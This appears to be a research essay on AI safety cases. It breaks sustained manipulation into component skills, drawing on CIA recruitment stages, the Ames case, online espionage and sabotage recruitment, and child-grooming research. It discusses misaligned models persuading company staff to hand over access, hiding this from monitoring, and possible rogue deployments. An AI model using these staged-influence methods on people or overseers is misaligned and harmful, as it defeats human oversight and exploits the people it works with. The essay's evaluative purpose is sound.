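# Espionage Recruitment and Grooming as a Guide to the Skills Sustained AI Manipulation Would Need

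## Why sustained manipulation is broken down into skills

Sustained manipulation is influence that one party builds up over weeks or months until another person does something they would have refused at the start. Intelligence services work this way when they recruit people to pass on secrets. Groomers do too, gaining the trust of a victim, and often of the people around the victim, so that they can abuse or exploit the victim and keep it hidden. Both practices are staged influence processes, in which each step prepares the next. They matter to the study of artificial intelligence because language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also hold a conversation, keep notes on it and resume it the next day.

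Ordinary safety testing can miss a model's ability to manipulate people. Tests might show that a model cannot break through the security of the company that runs it, but it would not need to if it could persuade an employee to use their password on its behalf. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) makes this point about the staff of AI companies, and it also applies to anyone with a key, the authority to sign documents or a dangerous skill. A claim that a model is harmless therefore has to cover what the model could get people to do, as well as what it could do with its own tools.

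### Safety cases and inability arguments

Developers have begun to make such claims in the form of a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define this as an organised set of reasons, backed by evidence, for believing that a system is acceptably safe where it will be used. It has four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. An objective can be numerical. In one illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues call the risk unacceptable if thechance of the system causing an event with a thousand or more deaths reaches one in ten million per year. The developer has the burden of proof, so the system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing.

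According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and carmakers and hospitals have since adopted them. Feakins and colleagues, who write from within safety engineering, think AI developers have adopted the name but left out much of the method. Engineers make an aircraft safe by reducing its hazards at every stage of design, and uneventful test flights are only part of the evidence that it is safe. AI developers, by contrast, tend to base their safety arguments on tests of a finished model.

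That criticism applies most strongly to the inability argument, the part of a safety case that claims a model could not cause the harm even if it tried. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes the argument's usual structure. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists the strategies by which users or the AI itself could cause the harm if nobody restricted the model. The team then designs proxy tasks such that any model that fails them could not carry out the strategies either. The model has to fail these tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it (trains it further) to pass them, and it has to keep failing them through whatever changes it undergoes while in use. The argument depends mainly on fine-tuning bringing out whatever ability the model has, and on the red team being about as good at thinking up strategies as the people and models it stands in for.

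A proxy task for hacking can run overnight on a spare computer, but a faithful proxy for three months of manipulation takes three months and requires a person to manipulate. No responsible researcher would let it continue to a harmful outcome.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

In ordinary speech, the meanings of persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion overlap. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which tested a Google model on 10,101 people, defines persuasion most broadly, as any form of influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion is the benign kind. The persuader is open about the goal and offers facts, reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these hold up to the other person's scrutiny. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens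 a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion forcibly narrows a person's choices, so it falls outside persuasion.

One relationship can contain all of these. Someone who befriends a government clerk might give honest reasons for a first favour, lie about who wants the documents, and later threaten to expose the clerk.

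Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. In their view, manipulation always does process harm because it fails to respect the target's ability to decide for themselves. It does outcome harm only if it works and the resulting change goes against the target's interests. European law focuses more on outcomes, because Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

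A safety case has to cover more than any of these definitions does. An employee who hands over a password for sound and honest reasons, or for money, gives away the same access as one who was manipulated. The worst of the damage may also fall on people who never spoke to the model. An inability argument limited to manipulation in the strict sense would not rule out honest persuasion or payment, so the argument has to cover every way of getting a person to act. Manipulation still most needs study, because a target who could see the whole plan would usually refuse.

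### What one conversation leaves out

Most of the evidence on AI and influence comes from single conversations, where the models do well. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They recruited participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and assigned each a policy on either college tuition for illegal immigrants or the minimum wage. Some participants then talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Others watched a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement or saw something unrelated to politics.

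In the first experiment, the chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20 percentage points compared with the unrelated material, while the advertisement raised it by 13.5 points. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was nearly 14 points. The comparison figure of about 6 points is weaker evidence because the advertisement failed to display, so the researchers adapted a result from an earlier study. In the second experiment, which used newer models, effects ranged from about 12 points for Grok 4 to 19 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The typical conversation lasted seven turns, and the participant typed 68 words in total.

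A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested AI systems against 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them, the AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further. In a separate test, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to charity. These results make it hard to argue that current models fail at persuasion in a single text conversation.

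But a recruiter or a groomer has to do several things that Chen and colleagues had no reason to test. The first is choosing a target. Software matched each participant with a chatbot, so no model had to find a person with the right access and some reason to listen. Contact ended with the chat, and the researchers measured opinions straight afterwards, so no model had to win back a person who had cooled off or grown suspicious. The final request was to mark a point on a five-point scale, which required no sacrifice from the participant. The conversation also didn't have to stay secret, and a participant could describe all of it to a spouse or an employer that evening without affecting the outcome.

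Two other experiments suggest that these omissions matter. One compares changing people's opinions with getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions, in two studies with 14,779 participants. In the larger study, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Yet the versions of the chatbot that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one study and 0.18 in the other, neither distinguishable from zero. With only fifteen conditions in the first study and eight in the second, the analysis could have missed a modest link. Packing the conversation with information worked well for changing opinions but ranked last of eight strategies for winning signatures. A test of opinion change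 is a poor substitute for a test of action, even when the action is as easy as signing a petition, and nobody has shown that the result carries over to acts that could get a person fired.

The other experiment tested persuasion over time. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. After four weeks for users to get used to it, the main experiment ran for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot had covert instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. That conversation shifted support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument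 shifted it by about 1 point, which was not distinguishable from zero on that measure, although a finer scale detected a small effect. Four in ten users in the covert group never encountered the message. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings encountered it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

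This does not prove that models cannot manipulate people over weeks. The chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained and allowed at most one mention of the policy in a relevant session. It was not trying to build a relationship and had no request to work towards. But the findings of Velez and colleagues do weaken the assumption that the effect of one conversation simply adds up over repeated conversations, so results from a single sitting cannot show whether models can manipulate people over weeks.

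### Splitting the outcome into skills

If nobody can run the full test, the practical alternative is to test the parts. Capability decomposition means splitting a harmful outcome into the separate skills it requires. To steal a painting from a museum, for example, a thief has to get into the building at night, silence the alarm, take the picture down without ruining it and find a buyer. A thief who cannot silence the alarm will fail, and evaluators could test for that skill with an alarm on a workbench, without a real theft.

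The example is flawed, though, because a thief who knows nothing about alarms might talk a guard into switching this one off. Knowing how to silence the alarm is necessary for only one of these two routes.

Let each known route to the outcome be a set of skills, *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on, and let *M* be the set of skills the model has. The model can reach the outcome only if *M* contains every skill in at least one route. To argue that the model can't reach the outcome, evaluators must therefore show that it lacks at least one skill from each route. This is much easier if some skill is necessary, meaning that it belongs to every known route, because a model that lacks it can't complete any of them. Passing every separate test doesn't show that a model can reach the outcome, because it may still fail to combine the skills over three months.

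This approach depends on the list of routes, and human practices that take weeks or months are a natural place to start one. Recruiters and groomers have to choose a target, keep up contact, make requests that could ruin the person who grants them, and hide the relationship from others, all of which the survey experiments leave out. Research and prevention work also document their methods, so an evaluator can see what each stage requires.

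A list of skills drawn from human practice can still miss methods that only a machine could use. In the contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage came from the quantity of information it could deliver. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost at once, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received coaching. Scale could similarly help an AI manipulate people over months. A model that can approach thousands of people at the same time may need much less skill in choosing among them than a case officer (an intelligence officer who recruits and directs sources), who can court only a few.

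### A person with a model, and a model alone

Whose skills matter depends on who is doing the manipulating. In misuse, a person such as a fraudster or an intelligence officer uses a model to manipulate someone else. A misaligned model pursues a goal its developers and users did not intend, and might manipulate people to achieve it without anyone's direction.

Policy documents tend to classify manipulation as misuse. The International AI Safety Report does so, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and places possible loss of control under malfunctions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* likewise covers harmful manipulation in its chapter on misuse and misalignment in another. This division can leave out manipulation by a misaligned model, and evaluators no longer regard misaligned models as a remote concern. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk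 Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the company's models to be very low but not fully negligible. METR, which evaluates AI models, later studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents, language models that act over many steps with tools and stored notes, plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment" inside these companies, running without people's knowledge.

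The same test result can support different conclusions about the two actors. A person who misuses a model brings their own skills, *H*, and the outcome becomes possible when *M* and *H* together include every skill that some route requires. The person can pick the target, decide what to ask for and when, open accounts, pay money, turn up in person, remember last month's conversation if the model does not, and stop when the target becomes wary. Evidence that the model is bad at any of these adds little to a safety case about misuse, because the person can do them instead. It can be enough for the model to contribute only labour, by writing patient and fluent messages to more targets than one person could manage.

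A misaligned model acting alone has no *H* to draw on. It has to choose the target, keep to a plan across many sessions, judge the target's mood from text, time the request, and hide the effort from both the developer's monitoring and the target's colleagues. It cannot get these skills from a human accomplice without first winning one over, which is the ability in dispute. Failure on a single necessary skill would therefore support an inability argument about a misaligned model, but might be worthless in an argument about misuse, where a human could supply the missing skill.

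The model's position is weaker in some respects, but it has easier access to people. An outsider who wants something from an engineer at an AI company must first find a way to meet them, while a model used inside the company already talks to the engineer every day, at the engineer's request.

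## How intelligence services recruit a source, stage by stage

An outsider who needs help from someone inside a ministry or a company has to find that person, win them over and keep them willing. Intelligence services have worked on this problem for decades. Randy Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes the agency's approach. Burkett calls a person who agrees to pass on secrets an "agent". This section uses "source" instead, to avoid confusion with AI agents.

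Spying for a foreign service looks like a bad deal. Sources risk prison or execution, and even those who escape both lose their job and reputation if exposed, and possibly their family. They cannot openly enjoy whatever they earn. Even someone who wants the other side to win can let others take the risk, which economists call free riding. A case officer therefore has to make the benefits of spying seem to outweigh the drawbacks. The CIA spreads this work over six steps.

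### The six steps

The first step is spotting, which means looking for people who could supply information that analysts or policymakers want. The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the CIA's wartime predecessor, told its recruiters to survey local opinion, industry and occupations, and to expect their first recruits to come from people who were already informants. Spotting fails if the officer can't reach anyone who has the information. It takes knowledge of institutions more than charm, because the officer must start with a question and draw up a short list of people who could answer it.

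During assessment, the officer checks whether a person on the list has the access their job suggests, and begins to work out their motives, weaknesses and suitability. The OSS taught its recruits to gather all this before any approach, including the person's religion and politics, because one bad source could endanger a whole organisation. Many recruitment attempts should end at this stage. An officer needs to read people well, from records and conversation, and to be willing to drop a promising contact who turns out to be useless or unstable.

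Developing means building a relationship while continuing to assess the person. In Burkett's account, the officer goes from associate to friend, then to sounding board and confidant. Helping with a visa or another minor problem creates a feeling of obligation and a reason to meet again. The officer also watches how the person responds to a first small task. The OSS advised recruiters to let the other person make the concrete suggestions at first, and to test reactions thoroughly before revealing their purpose. The attempt stalls if the person loses interest, and it may end badly if they report the contact. The officer must be able to build rapport, remember what the person has said, and notice hints.

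In the recruitment stage, the officer makes the pitch, the explicit request that turns the relationship into an espionage arrangement. Burkett recommends connecting it to beliefs and goals the person has already expressed, and presenting it as a chance that will not last. A refusal usually ends the attempt and leaves a witness who knows what the officer wanted, so the OSS told recruiters to leave themselves a way out. Much of the skill is in timing, because the officer must eventually ask to gain a source but will lose the contact by asking too early.

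Handling and training begin once the person agrees. The source now has to become both more productive and more cautious. The officer assigns tasks, questions the source about the results and teaches safe ways to collect information and travel to meetings. Burkett calls the life dull for both of them. For every hour on the street, an officer spends many more writing up the last meeting and preparing for the next, while the source still has to do their ordinary job well enough to keep it. Some sources burn out or break down. Others make so many mistakes that the officer suspends contact for the safety of both. At this stage, the officer must be able to plan and keep records over years, and to reassure a frightened person without making them careless.

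Finally, the officer either hands the source over to a colleague or ends the relationship. A handover works only if the officer's authority passes to the colleague, who has to continue a close relationship from someone else's notes. A language model that keeps no memory between sessions would face this problem every time it resumed a conversation. Ending the relationship requires a different kind of tact, because a resentful former source could reveal a great deal.

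The six steps cover what officers have to do, but less of how good officers do it. Burkett reports that the CIA calls its best performers "natural recruiters" and regards their ability as inborn, so its trainers miss chances to teach it. The cycle has nonetheless become a template for thinking about automation. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a report by the American policy group SCSP, for example, examines what AI could do within the cycle.

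### Two accounts of motive

CIA officers traditionally use the acronym MICE (money, ideology, compromise and ego) to explain why people spy. Money seems to have motivated Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who sold secrets to the Americans in Vienna in the 1950s while supporting both a wife and a mistress. Ideology fits the case of Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency who spied for Cuba for more than 16 years without a salary. Compromise covers blackmail and other coercion. Ego includes the wish for revenge, such as that of an officer passed over for promotion.

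Burkett thinks the MICE scheme has outlived its usefulness. It can explain why someone starts spying, but does little to explain why they continue for decades. Officers who use it also learn to look for flaws to exploit, and in time come to see their sources as flawed people who need controlling. An officer who believes that a source only wants money may treat a committed helper as a hired hand. Burkett cites Christopher Felix, a post-war operations officer who often saw colleagues cut off a source's funds to enforce discipline, and thought this would probably produce unreliable information. MICE also suits the Cold War official better than today's recruit, who may be torn between family, tribe, religion and nation.

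Burkett's alternative comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose six principles of influence make up the acronym RASCLS:

- Reciprocation: people feel obliged to return favours and even concessions.
- Authority: they tend to comply with those who appear to have power or expertise.
- Scarcity: they value an opportunity more when it may disappear.
- Commitment and consistency: having taken a position or a small step, they try to act in keeping with it.
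- Liking: they agree more readily with people who resemble them, or who praise them.
- Social proof: when unsure how to behave, they copy others.

The principles describe what an officer does, while MICE describes what a source wants. Popov's case officer, George Kisevalter, reminded him of an older brother who had opposed the Soviet regime, helped him look competent at his own job, and reinforced his belief that the state had betrayed Russia's peasants. Kisevalter also paid him. Of the principles, commitment matters most in turning a contact into a source. Someone who has handed over an internal telephone directory will find it easier to hand over something secret, because refusing would mean admitting that the first act was wrong. Psychologists have tested this kind of escalation in experiments, though with far less dangerous requests.

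Burkett also argues that coerced sources serve badly because they are angry and do only enough to escape punishment. Abroad, they also have more chances to deceive or attack the officer who threatened them. Police can offer a suspect a choice between jail and cooperation, but CIA training discourages the practice. Other services are less reluctant. In Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*, the intelligence scholar Tom Røseth says that people in Ukraine are often forced to cooperate with Russia, some because they have family ties there. Others first carry out tasks that they believe have nothing to do with Russian intelligence, and handlers then use this against them. Burkett's argument gives reason to doubt that coercion can keep a good source for years, but much less reason to doubt that it can produce a single act.

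The support for RASCLS is thinner than the article implies, consisting of general research in social psychology and a handful of case histories. In one of Cialdini's stories, a Boy Scout offers him a five-dollar circus ticket and then, as a concession, one-dollar chocolate bars, and Cialdini buys two although he doesn't like chocolate. Nobody knows how far findings about such small purchases apply to persuading someone to commit treason. Burkett cites no test in which officers trained in the six principles recruited more or better sources than officers trained in MICE. The case histories are all successes, interpreted afterwards, and with six broad principles to choose from, an analyst could find several at work in almost any friendship. Failed recruitments would be more informative, because officers might have used the same techniques in them.

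MICE still works as a description of motive. A 2026 study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, reported by Science Norway, examined 70 people convicted of espionage in Europe between 2008 and 2024. Their motives varied but still fitted MICE, and more than half had been paid. MICE and RASCLS are compatible if MICE lists what an officer must detect in a person and RASCLS lists what the officer can do about it. Someone could be good at detecting motives but bad at acting on them.

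### Aldrich Ames

In 1985 the CIA officer Aldrich Ames, who feared bankruptcy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered information on CIA sources suspected of being double agents in return for $50,000. He planned to do this only once. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, did not have to spot him, and it could assess him quickly because his offer revealed his access and his need for money. It still had to judge whether he was genuine, as it would with anyone who volunteered.

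Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's head of counterintelligence at the embassy, then had to turn Ames from a seller into a source. He paid the $50,000 and made no threats, although Ames had just given him the means to blackmail him. He presented Ames's safety as the KGB's main concern and promised to follow any rules Ames set. He pointed out that the KGB could hardly protect Ames without knowing who was in a position to betray him. Ames wrote out a list of names that, according to Cherkashin, covered virtually every CIA source inside the Soviet Union.

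The development and pitch stages merged into a single conversation. Cherkashin did not need months of friendship, because Ames had already taken the step that most recruits find hardest. Cherkashin presented the larger request as a way to reduce the danger this step had created, since Ames now needed protection from the CIA's own sources in Moscow. Burkett thinks that money alone does not explain the recruitment, and that liking, authority, reciprocation and commitment also played a part.

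Handling lasted nine years and earned Ames an estimated $2.7 million. It was also the weakest stage of the operation, because his spending helped investigators identify him. On a salary of less than $70,000, he paid more than $500,000 in cash for a house and drove a $40,000 Jaguar to work. The relationship ended with his arrest in 1994, and he was sentenced to life in prison.

Burkett takes the decisive conversation from Cherkashin's own memoir, published twenty years later, and a retired officer has obvious reasons to remember it as a psychological success. It is also impossible to tell from this case how much was due to Cherkashin's skill and how much to the KGB's money. Ames needed $50,000 and went on to receive $2.7 million, so he might have kept coming back to a much less skilled handler.

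How would an officer know that a source was really under their influence? Burkett complains that colleagues confuse influence with control and measure it by things they can withhold, especially pay. He proposes five questions about the source's behaviour:

- Does the source fully disclose who supplies their own information?
- Has the source tried to set limits on the subjects they will report on?
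- Will they admit to not knowing something, and take reasonable risks to find out?
- Do they knowingly hand over material that would get them into trouble if anyone discovered it?
- How closely do they follow instructions on collecting information and on travelling to and from meetings?

All five questions concern conduct that an observer could check, not how warmly the source feels about the officer. Ames's list clearly satisfies the fourth. His spending suggests he did worse on the fifth, if it covers keeping a low profile. Burkett gives no scoring and no evidence that the answers predict how long a source will last, so the questions are an experienced practitioner's checklist, not a validated measure. Using them still avoids an error that is easy to make with conversational software, treating a user's expressed trust as proof that the user would make a sacrifice.

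### How often the full cycle happens

Among Americans who have spied, more volunteered, as Ames did, than were recruited. The best figures come from Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), a report for the US Defense Department. It covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, and Herbig could establish whether they volunteered or were recruited in 207 of those cases.

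| When the spying began | Volunteered | Recruited by a foreign service | Recruited by family or friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 34 | 26 | 7 |
| 1980–1989 | 47 | 15 | 12 |
| 1990–2015 | 39 | 16 | 11 |

Over the whole period, 120 of the 207 (58%) volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57, a little over a quarter. They recruited 26 of 67 in the early Cold War and 16 of 66 since 1990. Friends and relatives recruited the other 30 and could draw on trust that had developed for other reasons.

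These figures don't disprove the cycle. Herbig counts people whom the authorities identified, and sources recruited slowly may be harder to catch. Seven of the attempts or transmissions in the database since 1990 went to the American public, usually through journalists, so some of the volunteers were leakers who never looked for a foreign handler. And Burkett describes how the CIA recruits foreigners, which may differ from how foreign services recruit Americans.

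Even with these reservations, the data suggest that a recruiter need not be able to perform all six steps. A volunteer has already done the spotting and supplied a motive, which makes much of the development unnecessary. A model that was bad at choosing targets or making friends could therefore reach the same outcome through volunteers, but it would still need to recognise a genuine offer and turn it into lasting cooperation.

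Lasting cooperation is also uncommon. Of the 67 people in Herbig's most recent group, 19 were caught before they passed on anything, and only 12 spied for five years or longer. More than two-thirds received no payment. Money was a motive for 28%, down from 45% in the 1980s, and divided loyalties came second at 22%. Burkett, using an earlier edition of the research, reports that 74% of spies exposed in the 1980s were motivated solely or mainly by money. The gap between 45% and 74% probably reflects different ways of grouping the cases and classifying mixed motives, and it is a reason to treat any single percentage for motive with caution.

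Meeting in person was the most common way to pass on information in every period, and it made up 57% of the methods that Herbig recorded for cases since 1990. But electronic files, which can be passed on without a meeting, rose from 3% of the media used by the earliest group to 28% of those used by the latest.

### Approaches through networking sites

Professional networking sites make the early steps easier. Their members publish where they work, what they have worked on and whether they want another job, which is much of what an officer once had to find out by asking around. On 3 June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint bulletin about China's use of such sites. AEI's *China's LinkedIn Espionage Is Only Getting More Advanced* (2026) calls the bulletin unprecedented.

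According to the bulletin, people working for Chinese intelligence pose as online recruiters and staffing firms for fake companies supposedly based outside China. Dmytro Syzov's *Chinese spies are using LinkedIn* (2026, in Ukrainian) reports that they choose targets partly by CV and then cultivate long-term relationships. They look for people with security clearances and for military personnel, especially in the Indo-Pacific. They also approach journalists, academics and think-tank staff who know nothing classified, because unclassified information can become valuable when combined with other material. Vinay Mishra's *Western Intelligence Agencies Flag Chinese Recruitment Scam Aimed At Sensitive Data* reports that the bulletin names LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, and that China has called the allegations false. LinkedIn responded that fake accounts violate its terms and that it works to detect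 abuse by states.

Britain's domestic security service, MI5, had given members of Parliament a similar warning in November 2025, accusing China's Ministry of State Security of using LinkedIn "to conduct outreach at scale" (PBS, *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*, 2025). The approaches often involve job interviews and paid reports commissioned through cover companies, according to NDTV's *MI5 warns UK lawmakers of Chinese spies posing as headhunters on LinkedIn*. The practice has continued. In November 2026, the Hindi newspaper Jagran described fake consulting firms advertising jobs to current and former American officials (*Chinese spies' new ploy to steal US government secrets*, 2026).

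A commissioned report combines several steps of recruitment. The client can test the writer's access, because the quality of the report reveals what the writer knows. The commission also gets the writer used to being paid, and it is a small first commitment that seems entirely normal. The client can then ask for something less public next time. Nobody has to say "spy for China" at any point, so the pitch, the riskiest moment in Burkett's cycle, may come very late or not at all. Refusals also matter less, because a recruiter who has sent a thousand messages expects most recipients to ignore them.

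Intelligence agencies have published little about how often this works. One alleged success is a 54-year-old air force squadron leader whom the Greek authorities detained in 2026 on suspicion of leaking NATO secrets to China. International Intrigue's *Is espionage on the rise?* reports that the first contact was apparently an offer of consulting work on LinkedIn, and that his handlers later met him in person close to a NATO summit. He also made an undeclared trip to China in 2024. If the allegations are right, LinkedIn took the place of a chance meeting at a reception, and the relationship that followed was fairly traditional.

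### People paid for single acts

Russia recruits people for its sabotage campaign in Europe through a much shorter process. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled more than 500 Russian diplomats, which made it harder for officers to work under diplomatic cover. Russian services now rely heavily on people who set fires, take photographs or deface buildings for money. The Swedish Security Service's 2025 yearbook describes some of them as "disposable agents" who receive both the offer and their instructions through social platforms, and whose fate afterwards often interests nobody. The Swedish study of 70 convicted spies found the same tendency in espionage. Elina Elveborg Lindskog, the study's project leader, says in Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex* that quick recruitments for limited assignments now complement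 long infiltrations.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague (ICCT) and the think tank GLOBSEC maintain a dataset of such attacks. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) reports that it contained 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators by February 2026. About 95% of the perpetrators were ordinary citizens with no formal connection to Russian intelligence. Forty-four had criminal records, and eleven were under 18, the youngest 16. Money was the main motive. Recruiters found young people on Telegram and TikTok, sometimes presented the tasks as a game, and often hid who the client was. The operators of one network of Telegram channels posed as British right-wing extremists and offered £100 for videos of vandalism against mosques and £2,500 for burning a police car.

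Very little of the recruitment cycle remains here. The recruiter does not need to know who has access to what, because almost anybody can set fire to a warehouse. The recruiter spots candidates by posting a public advertisement and seeing who responds, and may assess them by seeing whether they complete the first job. There is no need to keep up a friendship for months. Some people volunteer without waiting for an advertisement. According to ICCT, the group led by Dylan Earl, which burned down a London warehouse storing military equipment for Ukraine, approached the Russian services itself.

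Yet the word "disposable" exaggerates the difference. ICCT found that recruits often began with simple tasks for very small sums, then moved on to bigger, better-paid ones, in some cases major arson or bomb attacks. Of the 145 such people Bart Schuurman (2026) studied in *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, more than a third had taken part in several operations, and over a quarter had operated in more than one country. Intelligence officers appear to direct them through layers of handlers and intermediaries, often using Telegram. People who carry out several attacks give the police more chances to find them, so the true share of repeat recruits may be lower. But many of these relationships evidently continued, with pay and instructions in place of Burkett's confidences.

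German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but they rarely identify the perpetrators, so nobody can say how many Russia ordered. Cases reach court slowly. Latvia has charged four people in connection with a group that allegedly set fire to a company involved in a defence project in autumn 2023. In August 2026 a German court convicted a Ukrainian man over links to a Russian sabotage plot (Euronews, *Ukrainian national convicted by German court over links to Russian sabotage plot*, 2026).

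An intelligence service that wants years of documents from a ministry still needs someone with access who will keep coming back, so it needs most of the recruitment cycle. To get someone to set a single fire, it needs money, a large audience and a willingness to lose the person who responds. An argument that a model can't cause harm because it fails to build trust over months could apply to the first case but would hardly apply to the second. The second would depend on whether the model could obtain and move money, post offers where people would see them, and give instructions that a stranger would follow.

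## The stages of grooming and the evidence for them

Grooming depends on the target not knowing its purpose, at least at first. It usually takes longer than paying someone to set a fire, since that person knows roughly what the job is. Researchers have studied grooming most closely in the sexual abuse of children, where the groomer has to win over a child whom the outcome will harm, often in the presence of adults whose job is to prevent it.

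These researchers have not always meant the same thing by the word. Bennett and O'Donohue (2020), who are critics of the concept, point out that definitions vary widely and that grooming does not occur in every case of abuse. The Sexual Grooming Model is an attempt to settle the matter. Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor (2020), in *Validation of the Sexual Grooming Model of Child Sexual Abusers*, divide in-person grooming into five stages, each with its own function:

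- Victim selection: settling on a child who seems easy to approach and whom other adults do not watch closely.
- Gaining access and isolation: securing time with the child away from other adults, and weakening the child's ties to people who might step in.
- Trust development: getting the child, and often the family and community, to see the groomer as safe and caring.
- Desensitization: shifting the child's sense of what is normal little by little, so that the abuse does not come as a sudden break.
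- Maintenance after abuse: keeping the child within reach and silent.

The stages need not occur in the listed order. A parent already has access to the child and can skip the early stages. A groomer may work on trust and desensitization at the same time, or go back to building trust if the child resists. Winters and colleagues raise these possibilities themselves, and say that nobody knows whether every offender goes through all five stages.

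### What the experts agreed on

To test the model, Winters and colleagues first collected 77 possible grooming behaviours from 51 articles and books. They then looked for the people who had written on the subject. They had 99 names and working email addresses for 44 of them, and 18 completed the survey. Each expert rated the relevance of every stage and every behaviour from 1 to 4. An item's score was the share of experts who gave it a 3 or a 4:

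score = (number of experts who rated the item 3 or 4) / 18

An item needed votes from 14 experts (a score of 0.78) to stay in the model. All five stages passed with 16 or 17 votes each, and 42 of the 77 behaviours also passed. The experts rejected physical force and punishment but kept some emotional threats in the final stage. Burkett also gives coercion little place in recruitment.

Psychologists call this kind of result content validity, meaning that people who know the subject think the list describes it well. It doesn't show that offenders behave this way. The experts were also judging a list drawn from their own field's publications, and they were not asked to add anything to it. Winters and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but reply that experts who simply endorsed their own literature would have kept nearly everything, and these experts rejected almost half. The reply is fair,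 but it does not rule out a mistake shared by the whole field, which has learned much of what it knows from offenders who got caught.

### What survivors report

Asking survivors is a more direct test. In 2021 members of the same team turned the 42 behaviours into a questionnaire, the Sexual Grooming Scale – Victim Version, and tried it on 115 students who had experienced sexual abuse before age 18. Nearly all of them answered every question, and what they described in their own words fitted what the questions were meant to ask. All but one reported at least one of the behaviours.

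Larger studies followed, and the National Children's Advocacy Center's *The Manipulation (Grooming) of Victims of Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), a bibliography with abstracts, summarises them. Winters, Jeglic and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,045 adult survivors, who reported an average of 14 of the 42 behaviours. Seventy per cent remembered the abuser as nice, charming or likeable. Jeglic and Winters (2025) found grooming behaviours from every stage in a sample of only 24 people whose abusers were teachers or other educators. In the latest study, Jeglic, Winters and colleagues (2026) compared 918 survivors by their relationship to the abuser. Abusers with a role in the community used the most grooming behaviours, particularly to gain access and trust. Abuse by relatives began at a younger age and lasted longer. Abusers who were friends or romantic partners mostly abused adolescents and relied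 more on emotional intimacy.

In the 2024 survey, 99% of survivors reported at least one grooming behaviour. Older studies estimated that only 30 to 45% of abusers groom their victims. Most of the gap probably comes from the newer studies' low threshold for grooming. Many of the 42 behaviours are things that kind adults do, and people with no history of abuse also report several of them when describing a man they knew as children. A threshold of one behaviour would therefore classify many people who were never abused as having been groomed.

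Survivors are often the only witnesses, so their memories are the best evidence of what abusers did and how commonly they did it. Those memories can't establish what an abuser was thinking, although the scale asks survivors why they believe the abuser chose them. The scale also can't establish the order of the stages, because it asks whether something happened, not when. Everyone who fills it in has experienced abuse, so failed attempts are missing, as they are from Burkett's case histories.

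### Grooming in online conversations

The Sexual Grooming Model leaves out online grooming, which researchers can study by reading the conversations instead of relying on people's memories. An online groomer doesn't need a place in the child's school or home and, like the criminals behind romance-baiting fraud, may never meet the target. Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and colleagues (2022) reviewed 93 papers on grooming before and after the arrival of the internet. The strategies overlapped, but their timing and scope differed, and the later papers added deception, risk assessment and repetition. Some researchers describe online grooming without stages. The questionnaire in *Stability of Cybergrooming Victimization Among Adolescents*, for instance, covers five strategies (deception, gifts, interest in the victim's surroundings, sexualization and aggression), and a teenager can report any combination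 of them.

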